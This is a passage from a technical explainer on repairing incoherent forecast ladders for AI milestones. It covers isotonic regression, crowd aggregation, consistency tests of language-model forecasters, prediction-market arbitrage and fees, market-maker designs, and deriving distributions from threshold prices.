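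A second argument uses proper scoring rules instead of betting. Under these rules, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. The best known is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0, so lower is better. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that for every incoherent forecast there is a coherent one that scores better whatever happens, so forecasters can tell that an incoherent forecast is a mistake before they know the outcome.

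They also proved that no other forecast does at least as well as a coherent one in every outcome. A coherent ladder therefore has no logical fault to find, but it may still be badly wrong. Someone who puts 50% on all seven rungs of the Epoch index ladder, from 178 to 210, passes every check. Yet those answers imply a 50% chance that the record stays below 178, a 50% chance that it reaches 210, and no chance of anything in between. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives a more extreme example of a perfectly coherent belief, which is certainty that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%.

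### Two repairs for the same ladder

Isotonic regression puts a list of numbers into the required order with the smallest possible adjustment, measured by squared error. The usual method is to go along the ladder and, wherever a value is lower than the one before it, replace both with their average. If that average is lower than the value before it, that value is included in the average too. In the example, 0.35 and 0.30 both become 0.325, so the ladder becomes 0.20, 0.325, 0.325 and 0.60.

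Truncate-and-rescale changes the negative interval probability, −0.05 for year 3, to zero. The other intervals add up to 1.05, so it divides each by 1.05 to bring the total back to one. The intervals become 0.190, 0.143, 0, 0.286 and 0.381, and adding them up from the start gives a ladder of about 0.190, 0.333, 0.333 and 0.619. *Probability-Feasible Historical Transport* (2026), a paper on statistical methods for comparing trends, gives the general form, in which negative probabilities that add up to −b are set to zero and the rest are divided by 1 + b.

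The results differ because isotonic regression stays as close as possible to the forecaster's four answers, moving only the two that conflict, while truncate-and-rescale keeps the intervals in proportion to one another. Removing the dip in year 3 raises all the later cumulative probabilities by 0.05, and rescaling then scales all the probabilities down by about 5%. The chance that the milestone takes more than four years therefore falls from 40% to 38%, although the forecaster's answer for year 4 wasn't part of the contradiction.

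The table gives the total squared error over the four answers for each possible outcome.

| Milestone arrives in | Original answers | Isotonic regression | Truncate-and-rescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1.7125 | 1.7113 | 1.6893 |
| Year 2 | 1.1125 | 1.1113 | 1.0703 |
| Year 3 | 0.8125 | 0.7613 | 0.7370 |
| Year 4 | 0.4125 | 0.4113 | 0.4036 |
| Later or never | 0.6125 | 0.6113 | 0.6417 |

Isotonic regression does better than the original answers in every row, though usually by very little. The gain is large only for year 3, where the original answers implied a negative probability. Truncate-and-rescale does even better than isotonic regression if the milestone arrives within four years, but worse than the original answers if it doesn't, because the method raised the chance of arrival.

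Isotonic regression is therefore the better default when people have answered "by this date" or "at least this score" questions. It can also weight each rung by the amount of evidence behind it. If 30 people had answered for year 2 and 10 for year 3, a weighted average would put both at 0.3375. Truncate-and-rescale makes more sense when the interval probabilities are the original data, for example when a formula that combines several distributions has produced slightly negative values. If the interval probabilities are all positive but add up to 104%, they only need rescaling.

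Sorting the answers instead gives 0.20, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.60. *Improving Point and Interval Estimates of Monotone Functions by Rearrangement* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon, 2008) showed that neither sorting nor isotonic regression can increase the overall distance from the true values, as long as the true values are in order. Sorting is better when the true values rise steeply, and isotonic regression is better when they are nearly flat. If the true values for years 2 and 3 were 0.28 and 0.37, the sorted answers would each be off by 0.02 and the pooled ones by 0.045. If they were 0.32 and 0.33, the sorted answers would still be off by 0.02, but the pooled ones by only 0.005.

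These guarantees apply to the ladder as a whole, and a repair can still make an individual answer worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who puts 0.40 on a candidate winning by at least one point and 0.50 on the same candidate winning by at least five. Isotonic regression changes both to 0.45. If the right answers were 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. If they were 0.40 and 0.30, the total squared error still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025, but the first forecast was correct before the repair, so a reader who needed only that number is worse off.

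Asking the forecaster again is better if possible, especially when the contradiction is large. The forecaster may have misread one question, or updated one answer after some news and forgotten the other. Isotonic regression and truncate-and-rescale also leave a probability of exactly zero for year 3, which is unlikely to be what anyone believes. Fan and colleagues, who use isotonic regression on Polymarket's deadline ladders, raise any probability below 0.005 to that value before scoring, because their score would be infinitely bad if an event happened in an interval with zero probability.

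### How coherent people produce an incoherent crowd

A crowd's answers can conflict even if each member's answers are consistent. Suppose 40 sceptics think the FrontierMath record has a 30% chance of reaching 80% and a 10% chance of reaching 90%, while 10 optimists think the chances are 70% and 50%. On Metaculus, forecasters don't have to answer every question in a group. If the sceptics answer only the question about 80% and the optimists only the one about 90%, the crowd appears to give the harder threshold a 50% chance and the easier one only 30%.

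Weighted isotonic regression would put both rungs at 34%, which is coherent but misleading. If everyone had answered both questions, the averages would have been 38% and 18%, so the repaired figure for the 90% mark is still almost twice what it should be. The repair also removes the only visible sign that different people answered the two questions. The organiser would get a better result by asking everybody for every rung, or by calculating the crowd's answer only from people who answered both.

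Old answers have a similar effect. If a strong new model comes out and forecasters raise their probability for 90% without returning to the question about 80%, the two crowd forecasts reflect what people knew at different times. Metaculus bases its community prediction on a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, which reduces the influence of old answers. But if people update the rungs at different times, the weights will differ between rungs, and that can itself put the probabilities out of order. Question groups reduce the problem because, as christian explained when introducing them, forecasters can submit answers to several subquestions with one click.

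The last trade on a quiet rung of a market ladder may be days old, so Fan and colleagues leave out any contract that hasn't traded in the previous three days. With that filter, a later deadline was more than two cents cheaper than an earlier one on only 0.6% of the days they examined. Those were geopolitical markets, many of them heavily traded. The rate may be higher for AI questions, which have fewer traders and whose rungs are often on separate pages or sites.

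When everyone answers every rung and each person's weight is the same throughout, both the mean and the median keep the order. Each person gives the easier threshold at least as high a probability as the harder one, so the mean for the easier threshold is at least as high too. For the median, if the median probability of reaching 90% is 40%, at least half of the forecasters gave it 40% or more. They must also give at least 40% to reaching 80%, so the median for 80% can't be below 40%.

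Medians of bracket probabilities are another matter. The table shows three coherent forecasters who disagree about where the record will end up.

| | Below 70% | 70% to below 80% | 80% or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Forecaster C | 10% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| Median of each bracket | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
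| Mean of each bracket | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| Median of cumulative answers | 10% | 80% | 10% | 100% |

The bracket medians add up to only 30%. With other opinions, they can exceed 100%. If three people each split their probability evenly between a different pair of brackets, every median is 50% and the total is 150%. The means always add up to 100%. The last row avoids the problem by taking the median chance of a score below 70% (10%) and below 80% (90%), then subtracting. The result is coherent, but it makes a crowd that disagrees completely look confident about the middle bracket. Rescaling the bracket medians to total 100% would give each bracket a third.

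Averaging a panel's forecasts may not remove contradictions in its members' answers. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* describes a panel in which one judge gives a probability of 0.6 to two events both happening but zero to one of them happening. The panel's average has the same contradiction.

The order of repairing and averaging can also matter. In an example from Pettigrew's *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017), one epidemiologist gives a probability of 0.5 that a flu pandemic will happen in a certain year and 0.1 that it won't, while another gives 0.2 and 0.6. Rescaling each person's answers to add up to one and then averaging gives a 54% chance of a pandemic. Averaging first and then rescaling gives 50%. Repairing the answers with the smallest change in squared error gives 50% in either order here, but with isotonic regression the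 order can still matter. An organiser who can still contact the forecasters should look for contradictions before averaging, while it is clear who made them.

### Question formats that prevent contradictions

A forecaster who draws one continuous distribution for the best score can't give reaching 90% a higher probability than reaching 80%, because both probabilities come from the same curve. Multiple-choice questions similarly keep the probabilities of score brackets consistent. On Metaculus, a multiple-choice forecast is valid only if the options add up to 100%. If they add up to 98.5%, an "Auto-sum" button spreads the missing 1.5% over the options in proportion to their current probabilities.

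These formats have drawbacks. Forecasters can no longer answer only the rung they know about, because they have to divide the remaining probability among the other brackets. The options also have to cover every possible outcome from the start, whereas organisers can add questions to a question group while it is running. Brackets also bring back the tendency to spread probability evenly over the listed options.

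Auto-sum also hides careless answers from the organiser by turning them into valid ones. A forecaster who gives 35% for one year and 30% for the next has probably hurried or misunderstood something, and the organiser might want to treat that person's other answers with caution.

The format also doesn't prevent contradictions between dates. Someone who draws separate distributions for the record at the end of 2026 and the end of 2027 can still give a score of at least 90% a higher chance by the earlier date. A format in which all dates share one set of curves would prevent this, or software could compare the two distributions and point out where they cross.

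### Tests of language models

Language models now produce many forecasts, and they often answer each question in a separate session without seeing their other answers, so contradictions are likely. Researchers can easily study these contradictions by asking a model thousands of linked questions.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) ran an early consistency test on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. In one part, the models predicted quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-metre record or the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest, for five different years from 2025 to 2040. GPT-3.5-turbo's answers were badly out of order for 42% of these quantities and GPT-4's for 16%. Telling GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question reduced serious contradictions between its answers about an event and its opposite from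 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but its answers to reworded versions of the same question became slightly less consistent.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended this to ten checks. They counted a violation only if it was at least as serious as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The most important check for ladders is that an event can't be more likely than something it implies. OpenAI's o1-mini failed this check on 27% of pairs based on questions from forecasting sites and 18% of pairs based on news articles. It failed the check on an event and its opposite more than half the time.

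Paleka and colleagues also tested whether more consistent models were more accurate. Across all ten checks, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. For the ladder check alone, it was about 0.5 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.2 to 0.3 on news questions. They acknowledge that part of the correlation comes from better models doing better at both. They then adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to make them fit together. The adjusted answers were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. Answers can be consistent without being accurate, since a model that answers 50% to everything would pass several of the checks.

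More recent results depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) found that most models did very well on nested and mutually exclusive outcomes. But Andrews and Sarkar found contradictions in all 15 models they tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked, in separate sessions, about 14 related events for the next day. Their measure can be read as the smallest margin within which one could adjust each of the 14 answers to make them coherent. The margin was 0.2 percentage points for the best model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 points for the worst, Mistral Small 3.2.

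The more coherent models were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but some models' training data may have included the outcomes, which could have affected their accuracy scores. In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, adding a remark that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" made the answers much less coherent, and even a mention of having had coffee that morning had a measurable effect on coherence. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all contradictions.

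Yuan and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether repairs improve accuracy. They took 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that covers subjects such as economics, politics and sport, and generated related questions for each, including a ladder of nested events. GPT-5.1 answered every question separately, using web search. They then compared several ways of improving the answers, including a smaller model they had trained to read GPT-5.1's reasoning and reconcile each set of answers.

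| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of ladder order |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest adjustment that removes all contradictions | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 asked to reconcile its own answers | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten separate runs | −6.6% | −53% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −83% |
| Trained model without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −79% |
| Trained model without a penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −37% |
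| Trained model that sees ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −50% |

A negative change is an improvement in both columns. The smallest adjustment helped a little, in line with the theory. But the methods that removed every contradiction were not the most accurate, and GPT-5.1's own reconciliation made the forecasts worse. The trained model did about as well when either the penalty for contradictions or the related questions were removed. Most of its gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from learning how past questions turned out and from reading the reasoning, with little from making the answers consistent.

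Averaging ten runs needs no training, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from the trained model's. Anyone using a language model to fill in an AI ladder could put all the rungs in one prompt, as Andrews and Sarkar did with their 14 events, run it ten times and average the answers for each rung. If the answers are in order in every run, the averages will be too. Yuan and colleagues averaged answers to questions asked one at a time, so it is still unknown how much this combination would improve accuracy.

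## How markets keep linked prices consistent, and where they fail

When prices on a prediction market contradict each other, a trader can buy a guaranteed dollar for less than a dollar. This kind of trade, called arbitrage, is the main force that keeps the rungs of a ladder in order when each rung has its own order book (a list of offers to buy and sell), but it works only if the gain exceeds the costs.

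### The basic trade

Suppose at the start of April a Yes share in "by the end of June" costs 35 cents and a Yes share in "by the end of December" costs 30 cents. The event can't be less likely to happen by the later deadline, so a trader buys December Yes for 30 cents and June No for 65 cents, paying 95 cents for the pair.

| The event happens | December Yes pays | June No pays | Total | Profit |
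|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of June | $1 | $0 | $1 | $0.05 |
| Between July and December | $1 | $1 | $2 | $1.05 |
| Later or never | $0 | $1 | $1 | $0.05 |

The trader makes at least 5 cents on each pair without knowing anything about AI. The purchases push the December price up and the June price down, so the opportunity shrinks as more people make the trade.

In practice the profit is smaller. The displayed prices are often midpoints. If the best offers to buy and to sell are two cents apart in each market, December Yes costs 31 cents and June No costs 66, which leaves 3 cents. Then there are fees. Polymarket charges a trader who accepts an existing order

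number of shares × rate × p × (1 − p),

where p is the price of a share. A rate of 0.04 gives a maximum fee of one cent a share, in line with the 1% peak for technology markets that pineanalytics, in *Polymarket Fee Rollout*, lists from 30 March 2026. At that rate, the fees on this pair come to 1.75 cents.

The last cost is lost interest, because the money is tied up until the payout. The table assumes it could earn 4% a year elsewhere. If the event hasn't happened by the end of June, June No pays its dollar then. If it has, the December contract pays the guaranteed dollar, either as soon as the event happens or at the contract's deadline.

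| Guaranteed profit per pair, in cents | December contract pays early | December contract pays at its deadline |
|---|---|---|
| At displayed prices | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| After the spread | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| After fees | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| After interest, for the longest possible wait | 0.26 | −1.72 |

A trader who exploits a five-cent contradiction therefore either earns about a quarter of a cent or loses money, depending on a settlement rule. Polymarket says it pays a reward of 4% a year on the value of positions in selected markets, which would roughly cancel the interest in this example.

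The trader also has to buy in two order books, and the second price may change after the first purchase. But the calculation leaves out the $2 payout if the event happens between July and December. A trader who gives that a 10% chance expects another 10 cents per pair, which is more than all the costs combined. Buying for that reason is partly a bet on AI progress, but it pushes the prices in the same direction. If a large contradiction lasts, probably few people with an opinion are looking at the market.

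### What traders have earned on Polymarket

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) gives the best-known estimate of arbitrage profits, about $39.6 million on Polymarket markets that settled between April 2024 and April 2025. Around $10.6 million came from single yes-or-no questions, where traders bought Yes and No together for less than a dollar or sold them together for more. Another $29.0 million came from markets with several mutually exclusive outcomes, such as the candidates in an election, where the outcomes' prices didn't add up to a dollar. Trades between logically linked markets brought in only about $95,000, roughly a quarter of one percent of the total.

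To find linked markets, Saguillo and colleagues compared only markets with the same topic and end date. For each pair, they asked a language model to list every combination of outcomes that could occur together. Two unrelated markets with three outcomes each have nine possible combinations, so a shorter list indicates a link. Among 46,360 pairs of markets on the 2024 US elections, the model marked 1,576 as dependent. An automatic check reduced these to 374, and a manual check reduced them to 13. Many of the rejected pairs, such as winning a swing state and winning the presidency, were related but not logically linked.

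The $95,000 figure is weak evidence about ladders, because it comes from comparing only markets with the same end date, which excludes deadline ladders. Two markets also counted as linked only if they had outcomes that must come true together. A pair of yes-or-no threshold questions wouldn't qualify, because a score of at least 90% implies a score of at least 80%, but not the reverse.

How much of the $39.6 million was risk-free is also uncertain. Saguillo and colleagues treated purchases by the same account within about an hour as parts of one trade. An account that buys Yes, sees the price rise and buys No 50 minutes later has locked in a profit, but it could have lost money in between. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) used stricter criteria. It excluded single yes-or-no questions and counted only trades completed within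 minutes or converted into other assets within seconds. For the same twelve months it found $291,424, about a hundredth of the $29.0 million that the earlier study attributed to markets with several outcomes.

Gebele and colleagues found $1.12 million over their full sample, which covers events listed up to the end of 2025. Only $32,283 came from traders who assembled a complete set of shares to hold until settlement. Nearly all the rest depended on a conversion that Polymarket offers for mutually exclusive outcomes. In a market with outcomes A, B and C, No on A plus No on B pays one dollar if A or B wins and two dollars if C wins. This equals the payout from a dollar in cash plus a Yes share in C, and Polymarket will exchange the two No shares for that dollar and Yes share before the result is known. The trader gets most of the money back immediately and can reuse it.

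Polymarket doesn't offer the reverse exchange, so researchers can see whether the conversion matters. In order books from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 episodes of mispricing that traders could correct with the conversion and 2,098 that would have needed the reverse exchange. Of the 624 episodes whose duration they examined, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes.

The conversion doesn't help with the June and December contracts, because both can pay out. It could work for score brackets, which are mutually exclusive. As Fan and colleagues note, Polymarket often lists the rungs of a deadline ladder as separate markets, so an arbitrageur has to wait for settlement or find a buyer. The exchange Kalshi instead returns money early on some combinations of linked positions when part of the payout is already certain, though this may make the positions harder to sell.

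The closest test of a ladder trade comes from basketball. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, compared bets on a team winning with bets on the same team winning by more than a given margin. These are two rungs of a threshold ladder, and the trade is to buy Yes on the win and No on the larger win. Across 173 games they found 290 usable opportunities. Nearly all occurred during play, and those typically lasted 16 seconds. The median return was 1%.

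In 77% of cases a trader couldn't spend even $100 at the quoted prices. On average, about 15 pairs of shares were available, and a 1% return on those is about 15 cents. A trader who took all 290 opportunities, spending at most $100 on each, would have made $560 in a month, and Polymarket charged no fees on these games. No pair paid double, which would have required the team to win by a very narrow margin. A double payout is more likely with two AI deadlines six months apart.

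### Why locked-up money distorts prices

Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, measured how much return traders require for waiting. They model a price as

price = probability × discount,

where the discount is further below one the longer the wait. Polymarket's contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025 is an extreme example: for months a No share cost about 96 cents.

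To separate the discount from doubt about the outcome, they selected contracts where one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week and hadn't later collapsed. For each length of time to settlement, they then used the highest prices, where doubt should be smallest. The implied return averaged between 3.1% and 6.9% a year, depending on how strictly they defined the highest prices. Any remaining doubt makes these estimates too high. Near-certain contracts tended to be more underpriced the further they were from settlement, and correcting prices for the discount removed between 48% and 88% of that tendency.

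This discount can put a deadline ladder out of order even if every trader's beliefs are coherent. Suppose everyone thinks an event has a 97% chance of happening by June and a 98% chance by December, and both contracts pay only at their deadlines, three and nine months away. If traders require a 5% annual return, the June contract is worth about 96 cents and the December contract about 94. Applying isotonic regression to these prices would adjust them as if the traders' probabilities were inconsistent, when the reversal comes only from discounting. Dividing each price by its discount factor first would recover the 97% and 98%.

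The rungs of a threshold ladder all settle on the same date, so the wait for settlement is no reason for their prices to be out of order. The wait can still keep the price of a very unlikely rung too high.

### One market maker for every interval

Arbitrage is necessary because prices in separate order books can be inconsistent. An alternative is an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell and sets every price from a single distribution. *Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities* (Dudík, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduces two such market makers for quantities such as a stock index. Traders can bet that the result will fall in any interval they choose. Both designs build on the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule.

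The program first divides the range into N brackets that can't overlap and together cover every outcome. It keeps a count of the shares sold in each bracket, q₁ to q_N. The price of bracket i is

e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(q_N/b)),

where b sets how slowly prices move. These prices are always positive and always add up to one. The price of any longer interval is the sum of its brackets, so "190 or more" can never cost less than "194 or more". A trader who buys s shares in an interval with current price p pays

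b × ln(1 − p + p × e^(s/b)).

The seven rungs of the Epoch index ladder, from 178 to 210, make eight brackets. Suppose the program starts with 12.5% on each bracket and b is 100. A trader who thinks high scores are more likely buys 50 shares in "190 or more". The price starts at 50 cents and rises during the purchase, so the shares cost $28.09, or about 56 cents each. The purchase changes the prices of all seven rungs at once.

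| Record index value at the end of 2027 | Price before | Price after |
|---|---|---|
| 178 or more | 87.5% | 90.6% |
| 190 or more | 50.0% | 62.2% |
| 200 or more | 25.0% | 31.1% |

The trader expressed a view only about 190, but the program also raised the price of "200 or more" because it keeps the proportions among the brackets above 190 unchanged. Another trader who thinks that price is too high can sell "200 or more" without creating a contradiction.

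The organiser has to cover the program's losses. The program sells shares in the winning bracket cheaply at first, and if traders push that bracket close to 100%, it loses up to b × ln N. With eight brackets and b at 100, that is $208. But $28 was enough to move the price by 12 points, so a serious market needs a larger b. At 10,000, the same move costs $2,809 and the organiser could lose $20,800. That money goes to traders who moved the prices towards the truth, so the organiser is paying for information. Basing the starting prices on a forecast instead of making them equal can reduce the expected loss, but the organiser could lose more if a bracket with a very low starting price wins.

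Doubling the number of brackets raises the possible loss by only about $69 if b is 100. Finer brackets also require more computation, which Dudík and colleagues set out to reduce. In their example, pricing a stock index to the nearest cent takes 524,288 brackets. Their first design stores subtotals in a tree, so a trade changes only the entries along a short path rather than half a million separate numbers.

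Their second design runs several market makers, some with coarse brackets and some with fine ones. If the coarse market prices the lower half of the range at 50% and the fine brackets within it add up to 60%, the program buys the lower half in the coarse market and sells the fine brackets until the prices agree. It passes the savings on to the trader whose purchase caused the gap. The organiser can keep the maximum loss fixed, however narrow the brackets become, by giving finer markets less money. In simulations, splitting the budget between a coarse and a fine market gave accurate coarse prices almost as quickly as spending it all on the coarse market, and also produced fine prices.

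Neither design needs a large financial exchange. Carnegie Mellon University used the same scoring rule to forecast when its new computer science building would open. Participants could bet on any range of dates among 365 possible days, which made the market a deadline ladder with a rung for every day.

Separate market makers for different dates could still set contradictory prices, and Dudík and colleagues leave open how to extend their designs to two dimensions. For a small AI table, the ordinary scoring rule is enough. A record that can't fall has 330 possible paths through eight brackets over four quarterly dates, and one market maker covering all of them would keep prices consistent across the whole table. With b at 100, it could lose up to $580, compared with $832 for four separate market makers.

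### What this means for AI ladders

Most AI ladders have neither a shared market maker nor many arbitrageurs. The FrontierMath questions about scores of 80% and 90% are on different sites, and the 80% question uses play money, so nobody can make real money from a contradiction between them.

Prices can also differ between platforms that both use real money. In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026), Gebele and Matthes found typical gaps of 2–4% between equivalent contracts on different platforms, even among the most heavily traded. Some contracts that looked equivalent weren't. For New York's highest temperature, Kalshi used a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket used one at LaGuardia Airport, so a trader who took opposite sides on the two platforms, expecting no risk, could lose both bets. Two AI contracts that use different versions of a benchmark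 carry the same risk.

Wide spreads can make prices on one site look contradictory when they aren't. Suppose the best bid and ask are 30 and 40 cents for June Yes, and 26 and 36 cents for December Yes. The displayed midpoints, 35% and 31%, are in the wrong order. But traders can't lock in a profit, because buying December Yes at 36 cents and June No at 70 cents costs $1.06 and guarantees only a dollar. A probability of 33% for both deadlines fits all four offers. A better test than comparing midpoints is whether any coherent set of probabilities fits between the bids and asks. In this example, prices would fail that test only if the June bid were higher than the December ask.

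Even a contradiction that fails this test may persist if the price gap is only a few cents. Fees are another reason to expect more order violations on AI questions than in the geopolitical ladders that Fan and colleagues studied. Polymarket charges no fees on geopolitical markets, but its fees on a technology contract can take nearly two cents out of the gap.

Arbitrage can also make a price less accurate. Suppose the right probabilities are 20% by June and 30% by December, and the prices are 35 and 30 cents, so only the June price is wrong. If the June market has many standing orders and the December market has few, an arbitrageur's trades will mostly move the December price, perhaps to 35 cents, which makes the two prices consistent but less accurate overall than before.

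Prices that offer no arbitrage may therefore contain little information. The market maker's opening prices of 12.5% per bracket are coherent before anyone has made a forecast. Later, a single purchase moves every rung, so if the whole ladder rises after a new model comes out, the rise may reflect one person's opinion. The number of independent traders and the amount they have staked are better guides than coherence to how much thought went into the prices.

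## Turning threshold answers into a probability distribution

A threshold ladder gives the chance of reaching a few chosen values. Readers often also want a median, a range that will probably contain the result, or the chance of a value between two rungs. Working these out requires subtracting the probabilities of neighboring rungs to get the probability of each interval, and making assumptions about how probability is spread within the intervals and beyond the first and last rungs. Any contradictions between rungs need to be fixed first.

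### From rungs to intervals

Suppose the rungs are at c₁, c₂ and so on up to c_J, in increasing order, and the chances of reaching them are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_J. The intervals then have these probabilities:

- below the first rung: 1 − p₁
- from rung c_j up to just below the next rung: p_j − p_(j+1)
- at the last rung or above: p_J

*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, gives an example about US interest rates at the end of 2025. In July 2025, a contract on a rate above 4% had last traded at 40 cents and one on a rate above 4.25% at 22 cents. The difference of 18 cents implies an 18% chance of a target range of 4–4.25%. Subtraction is enough here because the central bank moves its rate in quarter-point steps, so the rungs match the possible outcomes.

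AI scores can land anywhere between rungs. The simplest assumption is that probability is spread evenly within each interval, which amounts to joining the rungs with straight lines. The score that has a chance s of being reached is then

c_j + (c_(j+1) − c_j) × (p_j − s) / (p_j − p_(j+1)),

where c_j and c_(j+1) are the two rungs whose probabilities lie on either side of s. Setting s to 0.5 gives the median, and setting it to 0.75 gives the 25% quantile, because a score with a 75% chance of being reached has a 25% chance of being missed.

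### The Math Arena ladder

Arena (2026) ranks AI models by having people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Its scores work like chess ratings, so a model rated 25 points above another should win about 54% of the votes between them. Polymarket has a ladder on the highest score any model reaches in Arena's mathematics category by 31 December 2026. On 25–26 April 2026, the ladder gave probabilities of 93% for reaching 1525, 70% for 1550 and 40% for 1575.

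| Highest score | Subtraction | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1525 | 100 − 93 | 7% |
| 1525 to below 1550 | 93 − 70 | 23% |
| 1550 to below 1575 | 70 − 40 | 30% |
| 1575 or more | – | 40% |

The chance falls from 70% at 1550 to 40% at 1575. Linear interpolation puts the median, where the chance is 50%, two thirds of the way across that interval, at about 1567. The same method puts the 25% quantile at about 1545.

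The 75% quantile is harder to estimate because it lies somewhere in the 40% above the last rung. The mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) also depend on where that 40% lies. The lower end matters less here. Struct's record of trades in a matching set of June contracts shows a Yes share for 1520 at 99.9 cents, so a model had either reached that score or was about to. If a model had reached 1520 by late April, the bottom 7% must lie between 1520 and 1525.

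The table compares three assumptions about the open interval at the top. The first gives it the same width as the interval below, so the distribution ends at 1600. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) uses a similar rule for inflation markets, basing the position of the outer intervals on the width of their neighbours. The second fits a normal (bell-shaped) curve to all three prices. The third assumes that the chance keeps falling by the same proportion every 25 points as it does between 1550 and 1575, from 40% at 1575 to 23% at 1600 and 13% at 1625.

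| Assumption | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | 90% quantile | Chance of 1600 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends at 1600 | 1567 | 1564 | 23 | 1594 | 0% |
| Normal curve | 1567 | 1567 | 29 | 1604 | 13% |
| Constant proportional fall | 1567 | 1577 | 47 | 1637 | 23% |

All three rows give the same median, but from the first to the last the standard deviation doubles and the probability of a score of 1600 or more rises from zero to almost a quarter. The median is therefore a good summary of a ladder whose middle rungs have probabilities on either side of 50%. Anyone who publishes a mean, a spread or a tail probability should also state the tail assumption.

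### What the quotes behind the last price allow

The 40% for 1575 was the midpoint of a very wide gap between the best offer to buy a Yes share, at 6 cents, and the best offer to sell one, at 74 cents.

If the right probability for 1575 was 6%, then 64% of the distribution lies between 1550 and 1575, and the median is about 1558. The probability can't be 74% if the 70% for 1550 is right, but any figure above 50% puts the median above 1575, the last rung, so the ladder can't be used to locate it. If the chance of 1575 was 70%, the median would be about 1582 if the distribution ended at 1600 and about 1596 if it ended at 1650.

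The quotes therefore support "1558 or higher" and set no upper limit, even if the other two prices are exactly right. Those two prices also had weaknesses. Struct's *Will any AI model reach 1550 Math Arena Score by December 31* lists 35 transactions by 18 traders on the 1550 rung, worth $362 in all. According to Orrery's *Will any AI model reach 1550 Math Arena Score by December 31*, a page from another market tracker, the same rung stood at 56% on 18 May. It had dropped 8.5 percentage points within an hour, although nobody had traded it for a day. The displayed probability can move without a trade when someone places or withdraws an order.

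Using the price of the last trade avoids that problem. Diercks and colleagues compared the two approaches on interest-rate contracts and found that forecasts built from midpoints occasionally had large errors, probably because of wide spreads on unlikely outcomes. So they use the last trade price, and carry it forward on days without trades. But in a thinly traded AI market, the last trade may be weeks old. Orrery's *The market moved* shows the 1575 rung falling 13.5 points in a day to 16%, when a total of $63 had been traded on the contract since it opened.

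Diercks and colleagues also limit the effect of a bad outer price. They start at the most likely outcome and work outwards, requiring each probability to be in order with the ones already accepted, so the more actively traded prices in the middle take precedence over a stale price in the tail. They found this more reliable than starting from one end. The method would help less on the Math Arena ladder, because the most likely interval was the open one at the top. It would start there, and if the 1550 and 1575 prices conflicted, it would keep the 1575 price despite the wide gap between its quotes.

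### The score so far

On 22 November 2026, the highest mathematics score on Arena's default leaderboard was 1537, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. That is about 30 points below the April median, in an interval to which traders had given a 23% probability.

The contract settles on a different version of the leaderboard, with "style control" switched off. Style control estimates and removes the effect of an answer's length and presentation on votes. When Arena introduced it, several models changed places noticeably, with GPT-4o-mini dropping below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rising. A score of 1537 with style control may be higher or lower without it. The contract also pays if a model reaches the threshold at any time before the deadline, and on 22 November more than five weeks were left. The default leaderboard suggests that the April prices were too high, but it can't settle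 any of the rungs.

### Straight lines or a fitted curve

The normal curve in the example has two adjustable numbers, a centre and a spread, so it usually can't pass through all three prices. The best fit comes from converting each probability into a number of standard deviations and drawing the closest straight line. It gives 92.6% for 1525, 72.0% for 1550 and 38.9% for 1575, all within two percentage points of the quoted prices. That error is much smaller than the gap between the quotes. The fitted curve's median is 1567, the same as with straight lines between the prices.

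The two methods respond differently when one price is badly wrong. If the 1575 rung is entered at 6% instead of 40%, linear interpolation still gives 1550 its quoted 70%, and the median is 1558. The normal curve shifts to fit the wrong price, giving 1550 only 56% and a median of 1552. A curve can smooth out small errors when there are many rungs, but with only three, a single bad quote distorts the fitted probability at every rung. Giving less weight to rungs with wide spreads would help.

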